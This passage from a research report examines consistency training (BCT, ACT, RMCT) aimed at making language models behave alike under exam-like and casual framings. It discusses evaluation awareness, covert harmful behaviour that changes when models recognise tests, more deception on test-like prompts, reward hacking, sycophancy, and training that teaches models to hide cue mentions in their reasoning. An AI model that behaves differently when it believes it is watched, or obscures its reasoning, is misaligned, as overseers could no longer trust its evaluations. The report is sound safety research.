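RMCT can change a behaviour only if some of the model's sampled responses to the cued prompt show the outcome and others don't. If every response shows it, T and p are both 1 and every reward is zero. The rewards are also zero if no response shows it. BCT doesn't have this limitation because it supplies a target that the model might never have written under the cued prompt.

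### Choosing and holding the reference rate

A developer can also use all the prompts in a set as references, rather than a single clean prompt, and pull every rate towards the mean rate. With rates of 40% and 5%, the target is 22.5%, so training lowers the first rate and raises the second. This symmetric version could help with signs of testing, because there may be no version of a task that is certain to be free of them. But if the outcome is bad, it also makes the model worse on the prompt that had the lower rate.

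Training can also aim for the lowest measured rate in the set, but chance biases this target downwards, as it does the worst-score rule. If ten prompts all have a true rate of 20% and the model writes 128 responses to each, the lowest measured rate will be about 15% on average, and training will push the rates on the other prompts towards it.

The reference rate is also a moving target. BCT uses a frozen copy of the model, but RMCT measures the reference rate again as the model changes. To limit drift, Imran and colleagues describe an optional anchor, which gives each response to a reference prompt

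anchor reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

where p₀ is that prompt's rate before training. A weight α sets the balance between the two rewards, and they set it to zero in all their experiments. They argue that drift wasn't a concern because each cue pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option, and nothing in the clean prompt singled that option out. This argument doesn't carry over to outcomes like hedging. Training a model to hedge less under an exam-like prompt could also make it hedge less under the casual one, and the target would fall with it.

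In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report a more extreme kind of drift. They trained Gemma-2-2B with the released RMCT code and asked it for single-letter answers without reasoning. At five of the seven learning rates they tried, the model collapsed to nearly the same output for every question. As with the simple regularizer, a constant answer satisfies the objective perfectly.

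An anchor with a weight of 0.5 prevented the collapse at one of those learning rates but not at two higher ones. The anchor may fail because, once the model stops giving a letter altogether, T and p are both zero for that letter, so the anchor reward is also zero and can't bring the letter back. In the original experiments, which used long reasoning and far fewer updates, accuracy on clean prompts didn't change significantly.

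Some outcomes have more than two values. Suppose half of a model's answers earn no marks and half earn five under one prompt, while half earn two and half earn three under another. Both averages are 2.5, so matching averages would not remove this difference. Imran and colleagues extend RMCT by treating each possible mark as its own yes-or-no outcome and adding up the rewards, to match the whole distribution. This version ignores the order of the marks, so a change from two to three counts as much as a change from two to five. For continuous quantities such as length, they propose matching the share of responses below every possible threshold, which takes order into account. They didn't test either extension.

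### One trained cue and five new ones

Imran and colleagues compared RMCT with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The training cue was an argument for a wrong option, presented as something the user had read, and the training questions came from two sets of reasoning problems. They tested that cue and five others on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The five new cues were:

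- a user's suggested answer
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- a wrong answer planted in the model's own earlier turn
- a series of examples with wrong labels
- a black square that marks the right option in several examples and then a wrong one in the test question.

Both methods significantly reduced switching towards the trained cue, and BCT reduced it more. On Llama, they reduced switching on the new cues about equally. On GPT-OSS-20B, only RMCT reduced average switching on the new cues, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to stick with a wrong answer inserted in its earlier turn.

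The methods differed more in how they affected the reasoning. In both models, BCT substantially reduced mentions of the trained cue and, on average, of the new cues. RMCT significantly reduced GPT-OSS-20B's mentions of the trained cue, but it didn't significantly reduce mentions of any new cue in either model, and GPT-OSS-20B's average for new cues rose. When the researchers trained on two cues instead of one, RMCT again lowered mentions, though by much less than BCT.

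They also trained control models on pairs of identical clean prompts. The BCT control mentioned cues about as often as the untrained model, so the drop in mentions under BCT comes from training on cued prompts, not from fine-tuning in general. A larger share of chance switches is also unlikely to explain GPT-OSS-20B's drop on new cues, because BCT barely changed how often the model switched towards them on average. Obfuscation is therefore the most plausible reading of the BCT result.

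The choice of test questions limits what the switch rates show. Without cues, Llama got 13% of the questions right and GPT-OSS-20B got 11%, roughly what guessing among eight or nine options would give. A model that is guessing loses little accuracy by accepting an argument it has just read. Exam framing, by contrast, usually matters on tasks a model can often do.

Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence on such tasks, because they counted only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. Llama gave a suggested wrong answer on 55.5% of these questions before training, 4.2% after RMCT and 35.0% after BCT. In the original experiment, BCT did better than RMCT on the trained cue. One reason for the reversal may be that this RMCT run used more training, with 1,213 questions and about 300 updates, compared with 64 questions and 16 updates in the original.

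The full size of the original effect has also proved hard to reproduce. Gupta and colleagues recalculated the original switch rates from the released logs and repeated the training with the same settings, presumably on Llama 3.1 8B, the only model used in both papers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model switched its answer towards the cue. Paired figures come from two evaluations of the same trained model.

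| Learning rate | Trained cue, original | Trained cue, repeat | New cues, original | New cues, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.0 | 65.0 | not given | 41.9 |
| 0.0001 | 32.5 / 34.6 | 49.7 | 43.8 / 41.4 | 41.4 |
| 0.000286 | 14.1 / 13.2 | 36.2 | 32.0 / 32.2 | 37.5 |

In the repeat, RMCT again reduced switching on the trained cue, but the effect at the higher learning rate was much smaller. A second repeat at that rate ended at 35.0% on the trained cue and 30.9% on the new ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that results from a run of only 16 updates may vary a lot by chance, and that a rounding step in their evaluation may have weakened the trained model. The lower learning rate produced no clear improvement on new cues in either version. Imran and colleagues pooled three learning rates in their main results, which avoids picking the best one but hides how much the effect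 depends on the learning rate.

RMCT needs few questions but many responses to each. The original experiment used 64 questions, with two prompts per question and 128 responses per prompt, for a total of 16,384 responses. BCT used 4,096 training examples, half of them general instructions, and about a quarter of RMCT's compute. In earlier tuning runs, BCT needed at least 2,000 pairs to reduce switching significantly, while RMCT did so with 64. Using more compute to reduce the number of questions could suit exam framing, where a person may have to check that each pair of prompts sets the same task.

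### Pressure that still reaches the reasoning

Training that rewards only outcomes can still affect what the model writes in its reasoning. If responses that mention a cue are also more likely to follow it, a penalty for following the cue falls more often on responses that mention it, which can train the model to stop mentioning it.

The earlier example can show the size of this effect. At a cued rate of 40% and a reference rate of 5%, suppose that the model mentions the cue in 80% of the responses that follow it and 30% of those that don't. Half of all responses then mention the cue, and 64% of that half follow it. Their average reward is

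0.64 × (−0.21) + 0.36 × 0.14 ≈ −0.08

Responses that don't mention the cue earn about +0.08 on average, so training discourages mentions even though they aren't part of the reward formula. This could explain why GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less after RMCT, though a larger share of chance switches could also have contributed. The pressure against mentions fades as the gap closes, whereas BCT targets never mention the cue, however well the model already resists it.

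Imran and colleagues cite Drori and colleagues (2025), who identify two ways that rewarding only a model's output can change its reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to reason in the same style. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces the two together. Imran and colleagues suggest that a developer could add a separate reward for mentioning a detected cue. They didn't test this, and a model could learn to add a stock remark about the cue that reveals little about how it reached its answer.

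Elstner raised another doubt about training on outputs, and it also applies to RMCT. A model may come to treat every prompt in the training set as a test, including the casual ones. Its rates then match and every reward is zero, so training corrects nothing, even if the model would behave differently with a real user.

### Outcomes for exam-like prompts

None of these experiments applied RMCT to exam framing, but the measurements on GPT-OSS-20B suggest correctness, format compliance and hedging as outcomes to match.

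Matching the rate of correct answers is risky because it can make the model less accurate. Suppose a model gets 347 × 286 right in 80% of its responses to the exam prompt and 60% of its responses to the casual one. If the casual prompt is the reference, a correct answer to the exam prompt gets a reward of −0.04 and a wrong one gets +0.16, so training lowers accuracy on the exam prompt. If the exam prompt is the reference, a correct answer to the casual prompt gets +0.08 and a wrong one gets −0.12, so training raises accuracy on the casual prompt. A developer who has the correct answers could instead reward them under both prompts, which might make matching rates unnecessary.

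Format compliance fits the method better, provided both prompts ask for the same format. For example, GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning met the code-repair rule every time under the exam-like prompt and 14 times out of 19 under the casual one. With the exam-like prompt as the reference, a casual response that meets the rule earns about +0.07 and one that breaks it earns −0.19. Training the exam-like responses toward the casual rate wouldn't work, because they all meet the rule and so leave no variation to reward. The model could still discuss the examiner in its reasoning, but not in its reply, where the rule allows only code.

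To detect hedging, the program should search only the final answer. If it also searched the reasoning, as the program in the GPT-OSS-20B study seems to have done, the reward would train the model to remove words like "unsure" from its reasoning, which is the kind of pressure RMCT is supposed to avoid. Even in the final answer, the model could easily avoid detection by switching to a hedge that isn't on the program's fixed list of words.

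Matching these rates one at a time can also leave differences in how often the outcomes occur together. If half the responses are correct and half meet the format rule, the share that do both could be anywhere from zero to half of all responses. A developer who cares about usable answers could define a single outcome with four values, one for each combination of right or wrong content and good or bad format, and match its whole distribution with the graded version of RMCT.

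## Building framing pairs and choosing which behaviour to copy

To train a model to behave the same way whether or not a prompt looks like a test, a developer needs many sets of matched framings. Each set needs a reference framing, and the model should behave on the other framings as it does on that one. Both were easy to find in the sycophancy experiments, where a researcher could delete the user's guess to get a clean prompt, and the model usually answered that prompt better. Signs of testing are harder to delete, and the model sometimes behaves better when they are present.

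### Where the pairs come from

The easiest method is to add a header to an existing prompt. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic built pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adding lines that call the scenario either fictional or real. Anthropic used the pairs to find a direction in the model's activations, but BCT or ACT could use them too, because everything after the header is identical. Such a line can strongly affect behaviour. When *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added an explicit evaluation note to a prompt, bias fell and mentions of testing rose in almost every model. A model trained on these pairs may learn to ignore only that line and still react to other signs of testing.

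A reader of Hua's notes suggested a subtler method that starts from real requests. Suppose a user asks about tax deductions and pastes in a wage statement. One model summarises the request, and a second model writes a new request from the summary alone. The new version will probably contain the small flaws of an artificial test, such as an income too low for the user's job or overly perfect grammar. Hua thought that the open models of the time would miss these hints and that simple headers would add less noise.

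They were discussing pairs for steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Training adds another difficulty, because the invented wage statement has different figures, so the correct answer to one request may be wrong for the other. BCT would then train the model to give wrong answers. RMCT could still match how often the model gives, say, an unjustified refusal.

A developer can also write several versions of a task and rank them by how much they resemble a test. A probe could measure that resemblance, but Devbunova's results show that it may mostly measure format. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) suggests another measure. It fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a company whose models print a special marker whenever they believe they are being evaluated, then trained the model to print the marker without first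 reasoning about whether it was in a test. Developers could rate each prompt by the share of replies that contain the marker, though this would only show how test-like the prompt seems to that model.

Rewrites also need quality checks. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from about 24,000 decision problems, such as which patient to treat first. They wrote framings that favoured the option a model had not chosen. A language model then checked that each rewrite preserved the facts, made the framing noticeable, changed nothing else and sounded natural. They also swapped the labels of the two options, in case a model preferred whichever one was labelled "A".

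Across three small open models, rewrites that appealed to particular values changed 36–47% of decisions, compared with 18–22% for plain paraphrases. More vivid wording changed 9–17%, no more than paraphrases did, so a developer who used those pairs would mostly be training on noise. The check on facts can also fail. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a model could reasonably treat those as different posts.

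Adding or removing tools also changes how test-like a prompt is, but it changes what a correct response looks like as well. Without access to an email account, for example, a model can only draft a message, not send it. Imran and colleagues argue that copying whole responses across such prompts would teach a model to call tools in the wrong format. Matching outcomes instead of whole responses avoids this, for example by comparing how often the model tries to disclose something confidential in each setting.

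Only logged requests from real users, used with their consent, provide a genuine deployment version. The developer still has to write the test version. Long tasks are harder, because the model in training may take an action that the logged model didn't. A simulator then has to generate what happens next, and its mistakes can reveal that the task is artificial.

### Why no test prompt is certainly free of cues

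A model may still be able to tell a test from real use after the marking scheme is removed. The remaining signs may be spread over many details, like the income and the grammar in the tax example, and a more capable model may notice details that its developer missed. Developers can find some cues by searching for them, but they can't prove that none are left.

A model's silence about being tested is also only weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test. In one task from *Value Leakage*, a judge found that most models rarely showed clear signs of recognising an evaluation in their reasoning, but many showed weak signs. The study also warns that the reasoning summaries companies publish for closed models may omit such remarks.

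Anthropic tried another check on Claude Opus 4.5 by sampling text for the user's side of the conversation. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, also by Hua, reports that when the evaluation was obvious, the sampled user turns sometimes included a remark that this was a test. The check is useful for discarding bad prompts, but passing it doesn't show that a prompt is good. Calling the two sides of a pair "more test-like" and "less test-like" is therefore safer than assuming that one has no signs of being a test.

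### Requests that should still change the reply

Consistency training should remove the effect of exam cues without teaching the model to ignore instructions. The simplest safeguard is to put the same request in both prompts of a framing pair.

| Text in the exam version | Should it change the reply? | What to do in the casual version |
|---|---|---|
| "Question 4 (5 marks)" | No | Leave it out |
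| "Show every step" | Yes | Ask for the steps in casual words |
| "2 marks for clear working" | Yes, since it implies a request for working | Ask for clear working |
| "Return JSON" | Yes | Ask for JSON with the same fields |
| "An examiner will check your reasoning" | It shouldn't change the answer | Leave it out, and ask for the same amount of working in both |

Automated tests often ask for JSON, a structured format that other programs can read, so the request may be a cue that the model is being tested as well as an instruction. If both prompts in a pair ask for JSON, training doesn't teach the model to ignore that cue. A developer could add prompts that ask for ordinary prose and use RMCT to match the rate of correct answers or refusals, while letting the format differ.

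The training data should also include sets where the header changes but the reply stays the same, and sets where the request changes and the reply changes with it. Without the second kind, a model could learn to answer every sum with just a number, which would satisfy the training objective but fail users who want the steps.

Both versions of a prompt should also state the same permissions and stakes. A model may reasonably delete files in a folder that the prompt describes as disposable and refuse to delete the same files from a company's server, whether or not anyone is testing it.

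### Which rate to copy

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests and 10% of comparable deployment tasks. In the table, we assume that training makes the model's behaviour under both framings fully match the chosen reference, and that this effect extends to new tests and real use.

| Reference | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 10% |
| Deployment behaviour | 10% | 10% |
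| Test behaviour | 2% | 2% |
| Average of the two | 6% | 6% |

If the effect doesn't carry over, every choice leaves the model at 2% in new tests and 10% in real use.

Copying deployment behaviour makes the tests more representative but does not make the model safer. In 200 test tasks, the developer would expect to see about 20 bad responses instead of 4. The developer could study these responses and then use ordinary safety training to reduce them, which is the order Imran and colleagues propose.

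Their own reward formula shows the cost. On a test prompt with a rate of 2% and a reference rate of 10%, a bad response earns

−(0.02 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ +0.08

while an acceptable one earns about −0.002. The developer is rewarding misbehaviour. There is some danger that this spreads beyond tests, because models fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour can start to misbehave more broadly. The deployment rate would then rise above 10%, and the target would rise with it unless the developer used the optional anchor reward. BCT has a similar problem, since about 200 of every 2,000 responses sampled from deployment prompts would be bad examples. Removing them would help, but then the developer is selecting for good behaviour as well as consistency.

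Training the model to copy its test behaviour rewards acceptable responses over bad ones. With RMCT, a bad response to a deployment prompt earns about −0.07 and an acceptable one +0.01. If the training worked in real use, it would cut bad responses from 100 to 20 per 1,000 deployment tasks. However, the tests would show 2% bad responses whether it worked or not, so the developer could not detect a failure from those scores.

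Averaging needs no clean prompt, but with equal numbers of test and deployment versions, it raises the rate in tests from 2% to 6%. The result also depends on how many versions of each kind the developer writes, and nothing about the model or its users justifies a particular mix. With three test versions and one deployment version, the average is (3 × 2% + 10%) / 4 = 4%. With one test version and three deployment versions, it is 8%.

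Models can behave better or worse when a prompt looks like a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's evaluation awareness and decreased when they increased it. Suppressing it also sometimes increased misaligned responses in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had little effect in Opus 4.5. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, however, models were more deceptive on the more test-like prompts, although rewriting the prompts had also changed the task. A developer should therefore measure the direction of the gap for each behaviour before choosing a reference.

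### Training on openly hypothetical scenarios first

Hua proposes first improving the model's behaviour by training on openly hypothetical scenarios, then training the model to copy that behaviour in realistic ones. The aim is for the model to behave well in every situation, so that it matters less whether it can tell which one it is in.

This would avoid some problems with honeypots, artificial scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* argues that developers shouldn't train on artificial honeypots if they also use them for evaluation. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots. It left those prompts out of Opus 4.5's training, but Opus 4.5 still mentioned being tested about as often. Hua's tentative explanation is that recognising a test helps a model work out what earns reward, so more realistic training scenarios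 wouldn't remove the incentive to look for signs of a test.

In the earlier example, the first stage might reduce misbehaviour in hypothetical scenarios from 2% to 1%, and the second would try to bring misbehaviour in deployment down from 10% to the same level. The second stage still needs realistic scenarios, which are hard to make. It also can't always copy the text of a response, because in a hypothetical scenario the model may write that it would report a fraud, while in a realistic one it has to decide whether to send the email. RMCT would fit better, with "reports the fraud" as the outcome.

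Hua wasn't very confident in the proposal, and also published some objections that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked about it. One is that a model may recognise the hypothetical scenarios as training data. It could then learn to behave well when a prompt is obviously from training, so its behaviour would still depend on a cue in the prompt, though a different one. The objection is reasonable, and nobody seems to have tested the proposal.

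### When the reference behaviour is already bad

Africa and Mani, in work presented at the ICML conference in 2026, provide the most direct evidence on what happens when consistency training starts from a bad model. They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including GPT-OSS-20B, and fine-tuned copies of them to have one of four faults:

- sycophancy
- reward hacking
- emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow such as risky financial advice leads to broader misbehaviour
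- reliance on a spurious correlation, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating.

They then applied consistency training and measured the fault again, in 602 runs altogether. Besides BCT and ACT, they tried five methods in which the model generates its own training responses:

- Self-confidence samples three responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
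- Diverse decoding generates candidates in different ways and uses a separate ranking model to choose one.
- Multi-view consistency keeps a response only if it agrees with the response in another format.
- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding asks the model to score its response and adds the score to the training text.

The table gives the results for BCT and ACT, with 20 runs for each combination. Changes are in percentage points, and a negative change means less misbehaviour.

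| Fault | BCT: runs that improved | BCT: average change | ACT: runs that improved | ACT: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 95% | −48.5 | 100% | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.5 | 95% | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 70% | −13.2 | 30% | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 35% | +10.0 | 10% | +18.8 |

Consistency training made the sycophantic models more sycophantic on average, though BCT's result isn't statistically significant. The increase came almost entirely from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Among Llama 3.1 models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-trained ones. The overall increase is therefore a weaker warning for ordinary chat models than it first appears.

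Irpan and colleagues had found that the same two methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models, because ordinary models usually respond well to clean prompts, whereas their sycophantic models often gave bad responses even to clean prompts. This is plausible, but their example of a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for a model to agree with, so it isn't obvious what the sycophantic response would be.

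For the other methods, they considered whether choosing among candidates was the cause. If higher-scoring responses are more likely to be bad, picking the highest-scoring of k responses makes the model worse, and more so as k grows. In most cases, though, the share of bad responses varied by less than 10 percentage points across scores. Sampling only one response also worked about as well against reward hacking as choosing from several. They conclude that the main cause is probably the overall difference between the training responses and the model's usual ones.

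Sycophancy may be an exception. It fell by 0.7 points in a control that trained models on single responses without selection, but rose by 4.2 points with self-confidence and 7.8 with self-refinement. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that selection increases sycophancy, but that conclusion is hard to reconcile with their nearly flat score curves. Self-refinement rewrites a draft rather than choosing among candidates, so its larger increase needs another explanation.

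One hypothesis is that consistency training strengthens stable habits and weakens variable ones. The training responses of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this is a comparison between two models, so it provides little evidence about whether either one behaves the same way when the framing changes.

None of the four faults involved a difference between tests and deployment. The lesson still applies, because the deployment behaviour a developer copies may also be faulty. Africa and Mani advise correcting stable faults such as sycophancy first, and looking for new ones after consistency training. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs.

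### The closest experiment to a direct test

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have applied consistency training to pairs of prompts that contrast test with deployment framing, or rubric with plain framing. Imran and colleagues list evaluation gaming among the next experiments to run with RMCT.

The closest experiment, by Gautam and colleagues, studied misbehaviour that depends on a trigger. They used inoculation prompting, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on harmful examples with a system prompt that asks for the harmful behaviour. The model then behaves well without that prompt, but restoring the prompt can bring the misbehaviour back. As in evaluation gaming, a piece of context switches the model between two kinds of behaviour.

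*Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* sampled 200 responses without the system prompt, then used BCT to train the model to give the same responses with the prompt present. As a control, it trained another copy of the model on 200 general instructions. After BCT, misbehaviour with the system prompt dropped to nearly zero on average across three models, and it stayed near zero without the prompt. Paraphrases of the prompt also elicited less misbehaviour.

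Each measurement used eight questions with five responses each, so even a result of zero out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate of about 7%. The experiment was also an easier case than evaluation framing, because the researchers knew the exact text of the trigger and the version without it already produced good behaviour. In evaluation prompts, signs of testing may be scattered throughout, and removing them may make the behaviour worse.

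### Using a trained copy to check evaluations

Given these uncertainties, Imran and colleagues advise developers to keep a consistency-trained checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) to compare with the main model, but not to deploy it. If the two behave very differently on an evaluation, the main model may have been reacting to signs of testing. Keeping the checkpoint out of deployment also reduces the drawback of copying deployment behaviour, because users never interact with the copy that learned to misbehave in tests.

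They don't yet recommend consistency training as a standard part of making deployed models. Whatever training pressure made the model behave differently in tests and deployment would still be there, and the model might satisfy both that pressure and the consistency training by appearing consistent only on prompts like those in the training pairs. The developer would then see a reassuring result even though the original problem remained.

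The copy can also make a sound evaluation look suspect, since consistency training may change more than the response to test cues, as BCT did when it damaged GPT-OSS-20B's general abilities. A control copy, trained in the same way on pairs of identical prompts, would help separate the two effects. If the original misbehaves in 2% of cases on a new evaluation, the consistency-trained copy in 9% and the control copy in 2%, the evaluation is suspect. If the control copy also reaches 9%, the fine-tuning is the likelier cause. Agreement between the original and the consistency-trained copy is weaker evidence, because the copy may still react to signs of testing that its training pairs didn't include.

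## Testing what consistency training has taught

The original experiments on BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT tested the trained models only with cues that name a wrong answer, and never moved the trained cue to a new place in the prompt. A model could pass such tests by ignoring every user suggestion, including correct ones, or by ignoring suggestions only in the part of the prompt where they appeared in training. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested for both behaviours.

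The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with all four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each training prompt opened with a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B", and the model had to reply with a single letter. About a fifth of the suggestions named the correct answer. The researchers recorded predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them. However, they made some of these predictions after seeing earlier results, and several of their most informative comparisons were exploratory, with no prediction made beforehand.

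### Correct suggestions lose influence too

To test whether the models had learned to judge suggestions, the researchers took questions that a model got wrong both before and after training when given no suggestion. They then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table gives the percentage of these questions on which the model chose the suggested letter, before and after training.

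| Method | Gemma, correct suggestion | Gemma, wrong suggestion | Llama, correct suggestion | Llama, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, and the two drops never differed by more than seven points. This isn't very surprising, because a model can satisfy any of the four training objectives by ignoring the suggestion. Even when a BCT training prompt suggested the correct answer, the target was the answer the model gave without the suggestion. For Gemma, that target differed from the suggestion in 144 of 239 cases.

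It is less clear that this is a loss. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, since an unsupported claim can happen to be true. By that standard, a model that ignores a bare "I believe the answer is B" does nothing wrong, even when B is correct. Ignoring well-supported claims as well would be harmful.

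Shapira and colleagues found signs of that trade-off in models they had not trained. Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a more credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Telling models to resist the user's views also made them less responsive to reliable sources. These results don't show how models would behave after consistency training, but they are a reason to test such models with well-supported claims.

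Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by using the correct answers. They kept the model's own answer as the target when it was right, replaced it with the correct answer when the suggestion was right, and dropped the other examples. On Gemma, averaged over several positions in the prompt, ordinary BCT reduced the influence of correct suggestions by 38 points, and the selective version reduced it by 24. But the selective version also reduced the influence of wrong suggestions by less, 23 points instead of 30, so the training had mostly become weaker. They cite a more promising result by Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. The resulting models still performed well when the cue was right, but this method requires verified answers.

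An exam header can also contain information that helps a model write a better answer, such as "2 marks for noticing that the sample is too small". A model that has learned to ignore marking schemes might miss this information.

### The effect depends on where the cue stands

Gupta and colleagues next placed suggestions at four points in the prompt. They measured how often a wrong suggestion changed an answer the model would otherwise have got right, and how much training had reduced this effect. Each pair in the table gives the percentage reduction for Gemma, then Llama. A negative figure means training made the model follow wrong suggestions more often.

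| Method | Before the question, as in training | Just after the answer options | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95.1 / 72.0 | 40.3 / −15.2 | 18.0 / −20.7 |
| ACT | 92.0 / 92.5 | 12.7 / 9.5 | 9.3 / 7.1 |
| AttCT | 91.2 / 92.0 | 6.4 / 7.4 | 2.5 / 5.4 |
| RMCT | 92.4 / 97.3 | 54.2 / 74.7 | 38.2 / 61.5 |

When the suggestion came just before the options, every method still removed at least two thirds of the effect, except BCT on Llama, which removed 45.5%. Results were weaker when it came after the options, and not only because later suggestions were more persuasive. Among suggestions that the untrained Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the effect before the options and 17% after them. New phrasings made much less difference than new positions, though the training data already contained 51 phrasings.

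The researchers had predicted that every method would lose at least 30 points between the trained position and the one just after the options. RMCT on Llama was the partial exception, losing only 22.7 points.

Training BCT with suggestions at all four positions raised the share of the suggestions' effect that it removed at the end of the prompt to 93% on Gemma and 55% on Llama. On Llama, the share removed at the start fell from 72% to 38%. Another version of BCT removed 85% of the effect at the end on Gemma, although all its training suggestions were at the start of the prompt. Unlike the main version, it trained the model to predict only the response and not the prompt. It also used a learning rate ten times higher and no general instruction data, so it isn't clear which change helped. BCT's poor results at new positions may therefore be due more to the main version's training recipe than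 to copying responses in general.

The numbers come from two small models giving one-letter answers without reasoning, but BCT and RMCT were designed for answers with reasoning. Work on larger models gives some support to the finding that correct suggestions lose influence. Gupta and colleagues cite Tang and Khanna, who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with targets like those of BCT and found that the models agreed less often with users who were right.

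### A model that prefers the letter D

A model that answers D to every question is right only when the correct answer is D. Any wrong suggestion on those questions names A, B or C, so the model never follows it. The measure in the last table would therefore give this model a perfect score for resisting wrong suggestions, even though it ignores the questions.

Something similar happened to Gemma, which after RMCT answered D on 54% of test questions even without a suggestion. Gupta and colleagues therefore recalculated the results more strictly, counting every wrong answer as following the suggestion and leaving out questions whose correct answer was the letter the model chose most often. RMCT's effect on Gemma then fell from 54% to 18% when the suggestion came just after the options, and from 38% to 10% when it came at the end of the prompt. BCT did better at both positions. On Llama, RMCT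 still removed 63% and 51%, so its advantage there seems to be real.

The same problem can arise with exam framing. If a model refuses everything, its refusal rate doesn't depend on the framing. When evaluators report a reduction in the framing gap, they should therefore also report the model's accuracy on plain prompts and the distribution of its answers or response types.

### The same attention heads still carry the errors

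Gupta, Zhang and Jin had earlier found a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. Some of them attend to the suggested letter, and others pass its effect on to the output. The new study used activation patching to test whether consistency training had stopped the models from using these heads. This method runs a model on one prompt while replacing some of its internal activations with those from another. If the answer changes, the replaced activations carry information that affects it.

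The researchers took the questions on which a suggestion still misled a trained model. They replaced the activations of seven attention heads in Gemma, or three in Llama, with those from the same question without the suggestion. This restored the correct answer in 60% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and method. The corresponding figures for the untrained models were 82% for Gemma and 65% for Llama. Replacing the activations of random heads in the same layers restored the correct answer in at most 12% of cases.

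So the models still use these heads when a suggestion misleads them. However, most of the remaining errors involved kinds of cue that were not in the training data, and RMCT left Llama with only five errors on the trained cue. All the remaining errors are also cases where training failed, so patching them can't show what the heads do when training has succeeded.

In a second experiment, the researchers copied blocks of attention weights from the trained models into the original ones. With ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before these heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrections, while copying the layers after them reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to weaken the signal before it reaches the heads.

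If the old route remains, later training might strengthen it again. Llama trained with RMCT followed 4.2% of wrong suggestions before 125 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, and 19.2% afterwards. But the rate for Llama without RMCT also rose, from 55.5% to 69.9%, so most of the increase may be a general effect of fine-tuning. Whatever the cause, a developer who continues to train a model should repeat the consistency tests.

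### Tests for a model trained on framings

For a model trained to answer exam and casual prompts the same way, the equivalent tests would change the header, its position and the setting, one at a time.

| Test | Example | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings | "This item will be graded", if training used only headers with marks | The framing gap is near zero with the trained headers but returns with new ones |
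| Other positions | The notice about an examiner comes after the question | The gap returns when the notice moves |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions describe the session as an evaluation | The model ignores the notice in a user's message but reacts to it here |
| Other languages | Exam and casual versions, both in Hindi | The gap has closed in English but remains in Hindi |
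| Headers with real instructions | "Only answers in JSON earn marks" | The model ignores the instruction along with the exam framing |
| Several turns | The notice arrives after three casual exchanges | Accuracy, caution or length changes from that turn on, though the request hasn't changed |
| Control trained on two copies of the plain prompt | The same tests on a model that saw no exam headers in training | The control's gap shrinks about as much as the trained model's |

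Evaluators need to list results for each new cue type separately, because an average can hide large changes in opposite directions. On Llama, BCT left the average effect of five untrained cue types unchanged at 42.1%, but the model followed a planted earlier answer less often (58% instead of 75%) and an argument for a wrong option much more often (74% instead of 51%).

Gupta and colleagues' four positions were all within the user's message, so their results don't show whether the effect of training extends to the system prompt. If the effect changes so much within one message, a developer shouldn't assume that it extends to a separate set of instructions.

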